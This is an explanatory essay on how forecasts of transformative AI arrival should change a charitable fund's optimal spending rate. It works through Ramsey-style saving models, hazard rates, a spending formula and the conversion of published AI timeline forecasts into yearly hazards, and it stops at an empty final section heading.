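# How the possible arrival of transformative AI changes the best rate of charitable spending

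## Why would the arrival of AI affect when a donor gives?

A donor can give money now or invest it and give later. Giving now does good sooner, but invested money usually grows and can pay for more later, provided that the fund survives and there is still something useful to spend it on. For about a century, economists have studied how much people should consume and how much they should save, and a small literature now applies their models to philanthropy. Powerful AI might end, perhaps within years, the period in which some kinds of donation do any good, and a donor who expects this has a reason to spend faster.

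*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the size of the effect but not what the AI can do, so forecasters and modelers usually substitute something easier to date, such as a system that can do any job a person can do at a computer. Their estimated date depends a good deal on the definition they choose.

*Arrival* is the event after which donations of a given kind matter much less or not at all, and its exact definition varies by model. The *window* is the period in which those donations can still be effective, and it differs between causes. A grant for research on making AI systems safe probably has to come before arrival, because afterwards the systems will already be running. The window for malaria nets is less clear, because nets bought after arrival would do little good if transformative AI makes poor countries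 rich, but would save about as many lives as before if it leaves those countries poor.

### A fund of one billion dollars

Suppose the trustees of a charitable fund hold $1 billion, which earns a return, *r*, of 5% a year after inflation. They must choose a spending rate, *s*, the share of the fund they give away each year. If they give nothing, the fund reaches $1.63 billion after ten years, $2.65 billion after twenty and $4.32 billion after thirty. If they give something every year, the fund grows if they spend less than it earns and shrinks if they spend more.

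| Spending rate | Grants in the first year | Total grants over ten years | Fund left after ten years | Fund left after thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $229 million | $1.34 billion | $2.43 billion |
| 5% | $50 million | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $803 million | $599 million | $215 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $1.07 billion | $197 million | $8 million |

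Trustees who spend 2% a year will have granted $229 million by the end of year ten and still hold $1.34 billion, which will be too late to use if grants can no longer achieve their purpose after that. Spending 20% a year gives away much more early on, but leaves almost nothing for the last seventy years if grants remain useful for a century.

The 5% row matches the annual rate that US law requires of foundations, according to Klausner (2003). *When Time Isn't Money* also notes that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, which then had an endowment of $24 billion, was paying out at about that rate. Bill Gates had also said that once an AIDS vaccine existed, the foundation would pay to distribute it worldwide, even if that used up the endowment. So a large donor was already planning around an event of unknown date, though in that case the event was a reason to hold money back.

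A donor who considered only investment growth would never spend, because the money could always be worth more next year, while one who worried only about AI's arrival would spend the whole billion at once. Diminishing returns are a reason to do neither, because in any one year a field has only so many good projects and people able to carry them out. The first $50 million goes to the best projects and the next $50 million to weaker ones. A billion dollars spent on a small research field in twelve months would mostly bid up salaries and fund proposals that nobody had thought through.

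Models use one number, η (eta), to represent how fast the value of the next dollar falls as yearly spending rises. That value is proportional to spending raised to the power −η. At η = 1, doubling a year's spending halves what the next dollar achieves, so the last dollar of a $1 billion year does one twentieth as much good as the last dollar of a $50 million year. The fraction is one four-hundredth at η = 2 and more than a fifth at η = 0.5. The higher η is, the more a donor wastes by spending in bursts instead of spreading grants evenly over the years.

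### Discounting without favouring the present

A discount rate is the percentage by which a planner marks down a benefit for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit 23 years away counts for half as much as the same benefit today.

Discounting a benefit merely because it comes later is hard to defend when the benefit is someone's health or life. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. At a discount rate of only 0.63% a year, a benefit at the time of Tutankhamun's death, about 3,300 years ago, would count a billion times as much as the same benefit today, hence the title of Giving What We Can's post *Was Tutankhamun a billion times more important than you?* (2013). According to that post, cost-benefit analyses typically use rates between 3% and 7%, which are acceptable for financial assets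 but not for gains in health.

Money differs from welfare because it earns interest. A person who can lend at 5% should value $100 today and $105 in a year equally, whatever they think about the welfare of future people. Ramsey himself distinguished discounting money from discounting welfare, and much confusion about "the discount rate" comes from treating them as the same.

Donors who value future people as much as present people still have a positive discount rate, because a benefit that may never happen is worth less than a certain one. A charitable fund might fail, a government might seize it, later trustees might spend it on something its founder would have disliked, or a pandemic or nuclear war might leave nobody to help. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends positive discounting on such grounds, and suggests that the justified rates are usually lower than those implied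 by people's behaviour. The background discount rate, δ (delta), is the yearly discount for all such risks except those from AI.

Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* advises GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes, not to discount benefits merely because they come later. It does recommend a discount of 2.0% a year for rising incomes, since the people helped gain less from a given sum as they become richer, and it tentatively keeps another 1.4% for uncertainty about the future.

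### Hazard rates and survival curves

The possible arrival of transformative AI is one more such risk, and models of it use two quantities from the study of mortality. The *hazard rate*, *h*, is the chance per year that the window closes, given that it is still open. The *survival curve*, *S(t)*, is the probability that the window is still open after *t* years.

With a constant hazard the curve is S(t) = e^(−ht). A hazard of 10% a year leaves a survival probability of about 37% after ten years. (A lottery held once a year, with a 10% chance of closing the window each time, would leave 35%. Most models let the risk run continuously, which gives the slightly higher figure.)

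The hazard is the chance that the window closes in a given year if it has not closed already. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance as of today that the window closes in the eleventh year is only about 3.5%, because it must first stay open for ten. If trustees reach the eleventh year with the window still open, the chance that it closes that year is the full 10%. The hazard can also change over time. A person's risk of death is low at thirty and high at ninety, and a forecaster may likewise think AI is unlikely to arrive next year but quite likely to arrive five years later.

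The table below compares the hazard with investment growth for trustees who spend none of their $1 billion for twenty years. The last column shows the $2.65 billion they would then hold, multiplied by the chance that they can still use it.

| Hazard per year | Window open after 10 years | Window open after 20 years | Expected usable money at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | $2.17 billion |
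| 2% | 82% | 67% | $1.78 billion |
| 5% | 61% | 37% | $0.98 billion |
| 10% | 37% | 14% | $0.36 billion |

At 1% or 2%, the gain from waiting is greater than the risk. At 5% the two roughly cancel, and at 10% the trustees expect to lose almost two thirds of the fund's usable value by waiting. This is only a first estimate, because it leaves out diminishing returns and δ and assumes that money is worthless for the purpose once the window closes.

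The hazard of arrival, *h*, differs from the hazard of catastrophe, though the two are easy to confuse. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, and its arrival carries a 10% chance of disaster, then *h* is 5% a year and the hazard of an AI catastrophe is 0.5% a year. Donors who fund safety research are trying to lower the 10%, but their deadline depends on the 5%, because they can no longer help once AI arrives. After the worst disasters nobody is left to help, and after a success the problem has gone. Trustees who included only the 0.5% in their discount rate would plan for an average wait of 200 years instead of 20. A grant that improves the odds at arrival doesn't change *h*, which would change only if a donor funded something that delays AI or speeds it up.

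### From national saving to patient philanthropy

The models build on Ramsey's work on how much of its income a nation should save. In one illustration, using invented utilities, he calculated that a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. He assumed that the community lasts forever, that later generations keep the same motives and do not selfishly consume what their elders saved, and that no misfortune destroys the savings. He considered the neglect of future wars and earthquakes the most serious gap, since they destroy the principal as well as the interest. The risks that these assumptions fail are close to what donors now include in δ. Few economists took up the paper at first; Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, counts about thirty-five years of obscurity before its revival in the 1960s.

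The idea of an uncertain deadline came from work on how people save for old age. Early models of such saving mostly assumed that people die on a known date, as *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* recounts. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, made the date uncertain. He weighted the value of consumption at each future age by the probability of being alive to enjoy it, a method that Bommier (2007) sets out in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*. The discount rate then equals the hazard rate of death plus any preference for the present in itself. Somebody with no such preference and a 2% yearly risk of death plans exactly like an immortal who discounts at 2%. The basic model of giving under AI risk is the same, with a fund in place of the person and the closing of the window for giving in place of death.

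Bommier doubts that the hazard of death should simply be added to the discount rate. Yaari's formula sums the value of separate years, so it cannot reflect a special dislike of lives that are both short and poor. People with that dislike will consume earlier, and their discount rate will exceed the hazard of death even if they are otherwise indifferent to timing. Trustees who dread having given almost nothing when transformative AI arrives would likewise have an extra reason to give earlier. Trustees who care only about the expected total of good done do not have this reason, and can add the hazard of arrival to their discount rate one for one.

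Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, applied this framework to donors. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists, who do not value welfare less because it comes later, should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. This is partly because less patient donors are already funding present needs, a situation that *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) analyzes at length.

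Also in 2020, Michael Dickens, who writes about the finances of giving, tried to estimate the discount rate such donors should use. In *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, he restates the rule of discounting by the probability that one's resources become worthless. He names three main ways this could happen: existential catastrophe (human extinction or a disaster of comparable permanence), expropriation, and value drift, the gradual change of a donor's or an institution's aims. 80,000 Hours adds abundance in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, pointing out that a gift saved for later also becomes useless if everyone in the future is fabulously wealthy. Transformative AI could bring about an existential catastrophe or this kind of abundance.

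How much the timing of gifts matters is open to dispute. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) used an early model to estimate that the best schedule gains 19% to 29% over spending at a constant rate, depending on the cause. Irlam called this only moderately important and warned that the method is no more accurate than the discount rates used in it. The case for waiting is also stronger for some causes than for others. An AI deadline matters most for reducing existential risk, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends investing to give later, grants that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing that risk changes over time.

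Expecting transformative AI soon can reverse the case for patient giving by raising the discount rate. Say the trustees of the $1 billion fund put δ at 0.5% a year. With a 5% return and no other risks to consider, they should let the fund grow. Suppose they also believe that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within forty years. Treated as a constant hazard, that adds about 1.7% a year, for a total discount rate of 2.2%, still well under the return. If they expect an even chance within ten years instead, the hazard is 6.9% and the total is 7.4%, which exceeds the return. Ramsey showed that when the discount rate exceeds the rate of interest, consumption starts high and falls, and the capital runs out. If money left over when AI arrives can do nothing more for their cause, the trustees should therefore make their largest grants first and spend the fund down.

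## What does a constant yearly chance of arrival do to the best spending rate?

If trustees treat the arrival of transformative AI as a constant yearly risk, they can calculate their best spending rate from four numbers: the return *r*, the background discount rate δ, the hazard *h*, and η, which measures how fast returns to spending diminish.

s = [δ + h − (1 − η)r] / η

Adding one percentage point to either the hazard or the background discount rate raises the best spending rate by 1/η percentage points, which is one point at η = 1, half a point at η = 2 and two points at η = 0.5.

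### Deriving the rule

Leave AI out at first. Spending an amount *c* in a given year does some amount of good, u(c), and the next dollar adds c^(−η) to it. The trustees want the largest total over all years, with later years marked down by δ:

total value = ∫ e^(−δt) u(c(t)) dt

Now let the window close at some unknown date, after which leftover money counts for nothing. The trustees weight each year's grants by the chance that the window is still open, as Yaari did with the chance of being alive. Satchell and Thorp, in *Discounting and Consumption Over an Uncertain Horizon*, derive this weighting for a family trust that ends when the family dies out, by working out the total for each possible end date and averaging the totals. With a constant hazard the weight is e^(−ht), and the total becomes

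total value = ∫ e^(−(δ + h)t) u(c(t)) dt

The hazard has simply joined δ, a result that Satchell and Thorp credit to a 1985 paper by the economist Olivier Blanchard.

The trustees still have to divide the money between years. On the best schedule, no dollar could do more good in a different year. A dollar held until year *t* grows to e^(rt) dollars, each of which adds c(t)^(−η), marked down by e^(−(δ + h)t). Setting this equal to the value of a dollar spent today gives

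c(t) = c(0) e^(gt), where g = (r − δ − h) / η

Yearly grants grow if the return exceeds the total discount, δ + h, and shrink if it does not.

A fund that earns 5% and wants its grants to grow by 2% a year forever can spend 3% of its capital in the first year. In general, its budget allows it to spend r − g, and substituting the expression for g gives the formula for *s*. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, a 2020 essay by Michael Dickens, has the same formula with every risk included in δ. The essay credits Ramsey with the result and Trammell with this way of writing it.

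The best share of the fund to spend is the same every year. If transformative AI has not arrived by year ten, trustees face the same yearly chance of arrival, the same investment return and the same diminishing returns to spending as when they started, so they should spend the same fraction of the money they have left.

### How the rate responds to the hazard

The table gives the best spending rate for a return of 5% and a background discount rate of 1%.

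| Hazard per year | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none: postpone forever | 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 37% | 21% | 13% |

(These are continuous rates. Trustees spending at 37% would give away about $317 million of their $1 billion in the first twelve months, because the fund shrinks as the year goes on.)

At η = 1 the best spending rate is δ + h, whatever the return. With a 10% hazard, the trustees start by giving $110 million a year and let the fund shrink by 6% a year, which leaves about $550 million after a decade. With no hazard, they would start at $10 million a year and let the fund grow. Yearly grants under the second plan would overtake those under the first after 24 years, but with a 10% hazard there is only a 9% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then.

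At a 4% hazard, the total discount equals the return, and the best spending rate is 5% whatever η is. Waiting neither gains nor loses anything on average, so the trustees keep their grants level by spending only the interest. Below 4%, steeper diminishing returns mean more spending now. The fund will grow, so trustees with η = 2 would rather move some money from later years to the present, where it is scarcer. Above 4%, the fund will shrink, and the same dislike of uneven spending makes them hold more back for later years, when money will be scarcer.

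This is also why the best spending rate responds less to AI risk when η is high. With a hazard of 20%, the total discount is 21% a year and the money earns 5%, so the next dollar granted must become about 16% more valuable each year to justify keeping any money. It becomes more valuable only if grants fall from year to year. At η = 2, grants need to fall by 8% a year, so the trustees start at a spending rate of 13%. At η = 0.5, the value of the next dollar responds much less to how much they spend, so grants must fall by 32% a year and the trustees have to start at 37%.

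The cell at η = 0.5 is empty for a different reason. Postponing any schedule of grants by a year makes every grant 5% larger. With η = 0.5, a 5% larger grant does about 2.5% more good, while the delay itself reduces the good done by 1%, so postponing is better by about 1.5%. The same is true every year, so no schedule is best, and the fund would keep postponing and never give. If AI arrival adds a hazard above 1.5%, the expected loss from delay exceeds the gain, and a best schedule exists. The fund then gives slowly if the hazard is just above 1.5%, and very fast if it is moderate.

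### What η is likely to be

So the choice of η matters a good deal, and there is only a little evidence about it. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives a reason to treat η as constant if giving opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few projects are far better than the rest and the pattern repeats at every scale. If halving the standard a grant must meet always doubles the amount of money that can be spent above that standard, then doubling the budget halves the value of the last dollar, and η = 1. If halving the standard more than doubles that amount, η is below 1.

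The same post reports that in 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for the charities that GiveWell recommends, and later wrote that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic (η = 1) by default. The choice between these values makes a real difference to the best spending rate. At η = 0.375, with the same return and background discount as in the table, each extra percentage point of hazard adds 2.7 percentage points to the rate. The trustees should postpone all giving if the hazard is 2% and spend 21% a year if it is 10%.

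Open Philanthropy has also simulated its own spending on that kind of charity, and found that it does best by spending roughly 8% to 10% of its remaining assets each year. With η = 0.375 and a 5% return, the formula gives the same rate if the total discount is 6% to 7%. That discount is not an estimate of AI risk, because the simulation covered many influences on how cost-effective future grants would be. But this large funder's planned rate is well above the 1% to 3% that the formula gives at η of 1 or 2 when there is no hazard.

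### The cost of misjudging the hazard

Dickens suggested in 2020 that improving the estimate of the discount rate might itself be one of the best uses of charitable money. At η = 1, the harm from a wrong estimate is easy to express as an equivalent loss of capital. If the true total discount is 11% and the trustees spend 3% a year for as long as the window lasts, they achieve as much as if they had lost 44% of the fund and then spent at the correct rate. If the true figure is 3% and they spend 11%, the equivalent loss is 75%.

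Overspending by a given factor is therefore worse than underspending by the same factor. Both figures assume that the trustees never change course. In a more realistic model, overspending would probably still be worse, because trustees who have spent too little can spend more later if the window stays open, while those who have spent too much no longer have the money. The best choice also depends on how likely the trustees think each mistake is. If they think a high hazard is much more likely than a low one, they should still spend fast.

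### The older estimates that favoured patience

The yearly chances put into the formula in 2020 were mostly small. Dickens calculated an average chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe of 0.23% a year, using a database of published estimates compiled by the researcher Michael Aird. The highest estimate was 0.71%. Adding even that to a background rate of 1% raises the best spending rate at η = 1 from 1% to 1.7%. However, these estimates measure the risk of catastrophe rather than the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives.

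*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* has a fuller list, which does allow for a good outcome that leaves everyone's money useless.

| Reason for discounting | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Superintelligent AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual | about 10% |
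| Changes in giving opportunities | −10% to 10% |

Some of these figures rest on thin evidence, as Dickens acknowledges. The expropriation figure comes from market history since 1900, during which two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, seized investors' assets nationwide. The 0.5% for institutions comes from Trammell's quick look at old foundations with well-defined aims. The top of the AI range combines a forecast from users of the site Metaculus, who then gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of emerging by 2043, with the assumption that money would always become useless afterwards. Dickens treated that assumption as an upper bound because he thought an AI could probably still use donors' savings to do good.

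The essay's total for an institution is 0.5% to 2.3% a year, leaving out changes in opportunities. The upper end looks too low, since the highest figures in the list add up to about 3.75%. The total comes to 2.3% only if one uses an AI risk of about 1.8%, from older surveys of experts, and counts extinction as part of that risk. Some of the survey figures are also too low. The essay converts an even chance of human-level AI between 2013 and 2050 into 1.11% a year, but the correct figure is about 1.9%, because a constant yearly chance of 1.11% would give only a 34% chance over those 37 years.

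His original conclusion still holds after the corrections. At η = 1 and a total discount of 3.75%, a fund earning 5% should spend less than it earns. But the margin is small, because raising the hazard by another two percentage points would make the fund shrink.

In surveys of people who had pledged to give or who identified with effective altruism, about a tenth stopped each year. An individual donor who expects to lose interest at that rate has as much reason to spend quickly as trustees who face a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI. At η = 1, that donor should give away at least a tenth of their savings each year, even before considering AI. Dickens suggested that such donors could avoid much of the problem by giving the money to an institution, whose values change more slowly.

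Changes in opportunities have the widest range in the table. GiveWell's inflation-adjusted estimate of the lowest cost of achieving the equivalent of saving a life fell from $2,066 in 2012 to $443 in 2019, partly because the estimates improved and partly because programmes were better run. If people learn each year how to spend better on a cause, donors have a reason to wait. Dickens guessed that for neglected causes this learning might outweigh everything else and make the whole discount rate negative. His guess for global poverty was 0.5% to 1%.

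In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (May 2026), Michael Dickens plans his own giving. He assumes that money stops mattering after the "singularity", his name for arrival, and puts the median date seven years away. He concludes that he should give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. A constant hazard with the same median would be 9.9% a year, for which the formula recommends 11% at η = 1. Most of the difference comes from his method of dividing the money evenly over the years before each possible date and averaging the results, which gives the earliest dates a large effect on the first year's gift. Both the 20% and the 11% are several times what he would have reached with the numbers from 2020.

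### Losing the purpose and losing the money

One objection to a list like Dickens's is that it adds together different kinds of loss. Extinction removes the value of spending because it leaves nobody for the money to help. Expropriation takes the money, but the people it would have helped still need it. For example, a family that would have received a malaria net still needs one after a government seizes the fund.

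If the trustees risk losing everything, the distinction affects how bad the loss is but not how fast they should spend. After a seizure they will give nothing, whatever they had planned, so those futures add the same amount to the value of every schedule. The best schedule therefore depends only on the futures in which the fund survives, and the weight of those futures falls with time exactly as it does under AI risk. When η is 1 or more, the usual curves make a year without grants infinitely bad, so any chance of seizure makes every plan infinitely bad too. Assigning such a year a low but finite value removes this problem without changing the best rate.

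The difference starts to matter when the trustees can lose part of the fund. Here are two risks that each cost the fund an average of 2% a year, and how each changes the best spending rate.

| Risk | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly chance of losing the whole fund | +4 points | +2 points | +1 point |
| 4% yearly chance of losing half the fund | +2.3 points | no change | −2 points |

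Trustees who lose half the fund can still make grants, and each remaining dollar does more good because they have less money. At η = 2, this effect is strong enough to make the risk of a partial loss a reason to save. Treating that risk as a hazard would wrongly raise the spending rate. Dickens therefore counts only total losses in the discount rate and treats partial losses as part of the return on investment.

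*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* points out that donors with the same aims can keep their money in different countries and institutions. If they split it equally among twenty funds, and a government seizes one fund or its board abandons the mission, the group loses only 5%. Splitting the money replaces a small chance of total loss with something more like a slightly lower return, which Dickens thinks is usually a good trade. It doesn't help with AI, because arrival would close the spending window for all twenty funds on the same day.

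### What the formula takes for granted

A constant hazard is the least realistic of the assumptions, and if the hazard changes, the best share of the fund to spend changes too. The families that Satchell and Thorp studied are most likely to die out in the early generations, and the hazard falls from about 1.1% a year to 0.4% over two centuries. With a return of 4.75%, the best spending rate for a trust for such a family starts at about 1.65%, compared with 1.54% for a trust that never ends, and slowly declines.

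The formula also assigns no value to money left over at the end. Although this is close to true by definition for a family trust, for a charitable fund it is a prediction about the world after AI arrives. If leftover money would still do some good, the trustees have less reason to spend quickly than *h* alone implies.

The rule assumes a steady 5% return, but real investments fluctuate. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out a version for risky investments, which replaces *r* with a risk-adjusted return. In that kind of model, the discount rate affects how fast a donor should spend but not what they should invest in, and *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* finds that the practical exceptions are too small to matter. Neither result covers investments whose returns depend on AI, which might do best in the futures where donors have little time left to spend usefully.

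Finally, the formula assumes that no one else funds the same cause and that the trustees' spending has no effect on *h*, although some donors give specifically to delay arrival. If there are other funders, η applies to everyone's combined spending, so a small donor's grants hardly change the value of the next dollar. The small donor may then do best to spend everything at once if the others are giving too slowly, or to hold everything back if they are giving too fast.

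## How is a forecast of AI arrival turned into a hazard rate?

Forecasters publish probabilities by date, such as an even chance of general AI by a certain month, but the spending formula uses a yearly hazard rate. To convert them, trustees choose the event that would end their opportunity to spend effectively, find a forecast that gives its probability by at least two dates, draw a survival curve through those points and calculate the hazard rate from the curve. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but choosing the event and deciding what rate to assume after the last forecast date are harder.

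### From dates to hazards

If a forecast gives only a median date, trustees can assume a constant hazard. The survival curve e^(−ht) must then fall to one half at the median, so

h = ln 2 / (years to the median) ≈ 0.69 / (years to the median)

In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the median date for the first general AI system at 8 November 2030. All the current hazards below are calculated from the start of December 2026. The median date is 3.9 years after that, so the shortcut gives a hazard of 18% a year.

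The same forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by 26 March 2028 and a three-in-four chance by October 2036. With two dates, t₁ and t₂, the average hazard between them is

h = ln[S(t₁) / S(t₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

Survival falls from 100% to 75% in the first 1.3 years, which is a hazard of 22% a year. It takes another 2.6 years to fall to 50% (15% a year) and a further 5.9 years to fall to 25% (12% a year). The shortcut's 18% is therefore too low for the next year or so and too high for the 2030s.

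Trustees who want a smooth curve can use a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machines:

S(t) = exp[−(t/a)^k]

Here *a* sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. A curve through the two outer Metaculus dates has *a* = 6.5 years and *k* = 0.78, and its median is only about six weeks later than the forecasters' median. The hazard on this curve is 18% after one year, 13% after five and 11% after ten.

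A forecast's hazard rate can reasonably decline over time. In a reader discussion, the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, pointed out that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over a longer period. Forecasters are also unsure how hard transformative AI is to build, and each year without its arrival makes it more likely that it is hard.

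The shortcut can greatly overstate the hazard when some of a forecast's probability falls on dates that have already passed. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with a median of 3 September 2027. That is nine months away, so the shortcut gives a hazard of 92% a year. But the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the probability is already in the past. Trustees who are sure that no such system exists yet should discard that quarter. Between the lower quartile and the median, the forecast probability that no such system has arrived falls from 75% to 50% over about a year, which gives a hazard of 43% a year.

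### Forecasts of different events

The choice of event can change the hazard rate by a factor of four, even when the same people forecast both events. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 as the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 as the equivalent year for the automation of every occupation. The shortcut turns these dates into hazard rates of 4.3% and 1.0% a year. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the wording of the questions probably explains some of the 56-year gap, but AI Impacts is not sure what else does. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies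 are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

The Metaculus question covers a single system that passes several tests. One test is a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, as quoted by Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind, so an AI that could do remote office jobs might not qualify. It doesn't require long-term projects or new scientific ideas, so a system that did qualify might be unable to do most of those jobs.

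*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of a more demanding event. The event occurs if more than half of the panel agrees that a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the forecast chances are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

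Those last three figures leave out the possibility that AGI (artificial general intelligence) doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying them by 80% gives chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the median from 2050 to about 2057. The shortcut hazard falls from 2.9% to 2.2%. This adjustment combines the median answers to separate questions, so the result may not match any one expert's view.

The AI Futures Project forecasts events inside AI companies, such as the arrival of an automated coder. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead put the chance of one arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident.

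In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two later stages in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their term for AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

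| Forecast | Event | Period | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | to end of 2039 | 1.7% |
| | | 2040 to 2050 | 2.6% |
| | | 2051 to 2065 | 2.7% |
| | | 2066 to 2099 | 2.0% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | to March 2028 | 22% |
| | | to November 2030 | 15% |
| | | to October 2036 | 12% |
| AI Futures Project, August (Halstead) | Automated coder | to January 2030 | 30% |
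| | | to January 2035 | 14% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | to January 2028 | 40% to 97% |

(A continuous hazard of 97% a year still leaves a 38% chance of getting through the year.)

Some of the difference between 2% and 97% arises because the forecasts are about different events. An automated coder could exist for years before most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists. A donor who funds research at AI companies might lose the chance to help at about the time research is automated, while a donor who funds malaria nets might be able to help until the economy changes. These donors should use different rows of the table even if they agree about everything else.

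When the forecast date is near, the hazard rate depends heavily on exactly which date is meant. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The new estimate implies a hazard rate of 97% a year if "by 2028" means by the start of that year, but 50% a year if it means by the end.

### How far to trust the forecasts

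Recent AI progress is evidence against the lowest hazard rates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. One of the Institute's own survey questions fits this pattern. It asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

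This is evidence about the next year or two of progress on measurable tasks. It doesn't show that experts are equally wrong about when AI will match professionals in every office occupation, where the last few tasks may take much longer than the first ones.

The fastest forecasters have made errors in the other direction. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. Three months later it estimated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario, mainly because of a new METR report on progress at the AI company Anthropic. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was advancing at twice the historical rate, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the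 writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Any hazard rate derived from these forecasts is provisional, because the forecasts can change within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, who expects the earliest arrival of the AI Futures forecasters, gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, which implies a hazard rate of 33% a year counting from December. By November he thought it likely to arrive in 2027, which implies at least 64% a year. Between June and October, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027.

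### A proposal to GiveWell

The shortcut also appears in a dispute about how to compare charities. GiveWell used a discount rate of 4% a year, although one of the two staff members who worked on the rate preferred 6%. The 4% included 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe or a major economic change would prevent the expected benefits. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that transformative AI would be such a change and that 1.4% was too low to account for it.

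OscarD used two forecasts of transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher, gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040, and an earlier AI Impacts survey had a median of 2059. If the hazard rate, or yearly chance of arrival, is a constant *x*, an even chance within 18 years means that (1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x is 3.8%. An even chance within 37 years gives 1.9%. After allowing for other risks, he suggested total discount rates of about 7% and 5%. The benefits of deworming charities come largely as higher earnings many years later, so their estimated cost-effectiveness would fall by about 45% at a 7% discount rate and by 19% at 5%.

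The post calls the constant rate naive. OscarD thought arrival was more likely in the later years before 2040 than the earlier ones, and that a proper model would track the chance, year by year, that no major change had happened yet. A commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that the poorest countries might not feel the effects until years after arrival. OscarD accepted that this weakened his conclusion.

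In a companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, OscarD argued that GiveWell should average over several possible discount rates instead of choosing one, which raises the estimated value of distant benefits. At 4% a year, a benefit that comes 40 years from now keeps 20% of its value. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the benefit keeps 45% or 9%, an average of 27%, the same as at a single rate of 3.3%. The charity analysts at SoGive also suggested that GiveWell consider a declining rate because of this uncertainty. The two proposals partly offset each other, because the prospect of AI raises the average discount rate while doubt about its date lowers the rate that should apply to distant benefits.

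### Spending when the hazard changes

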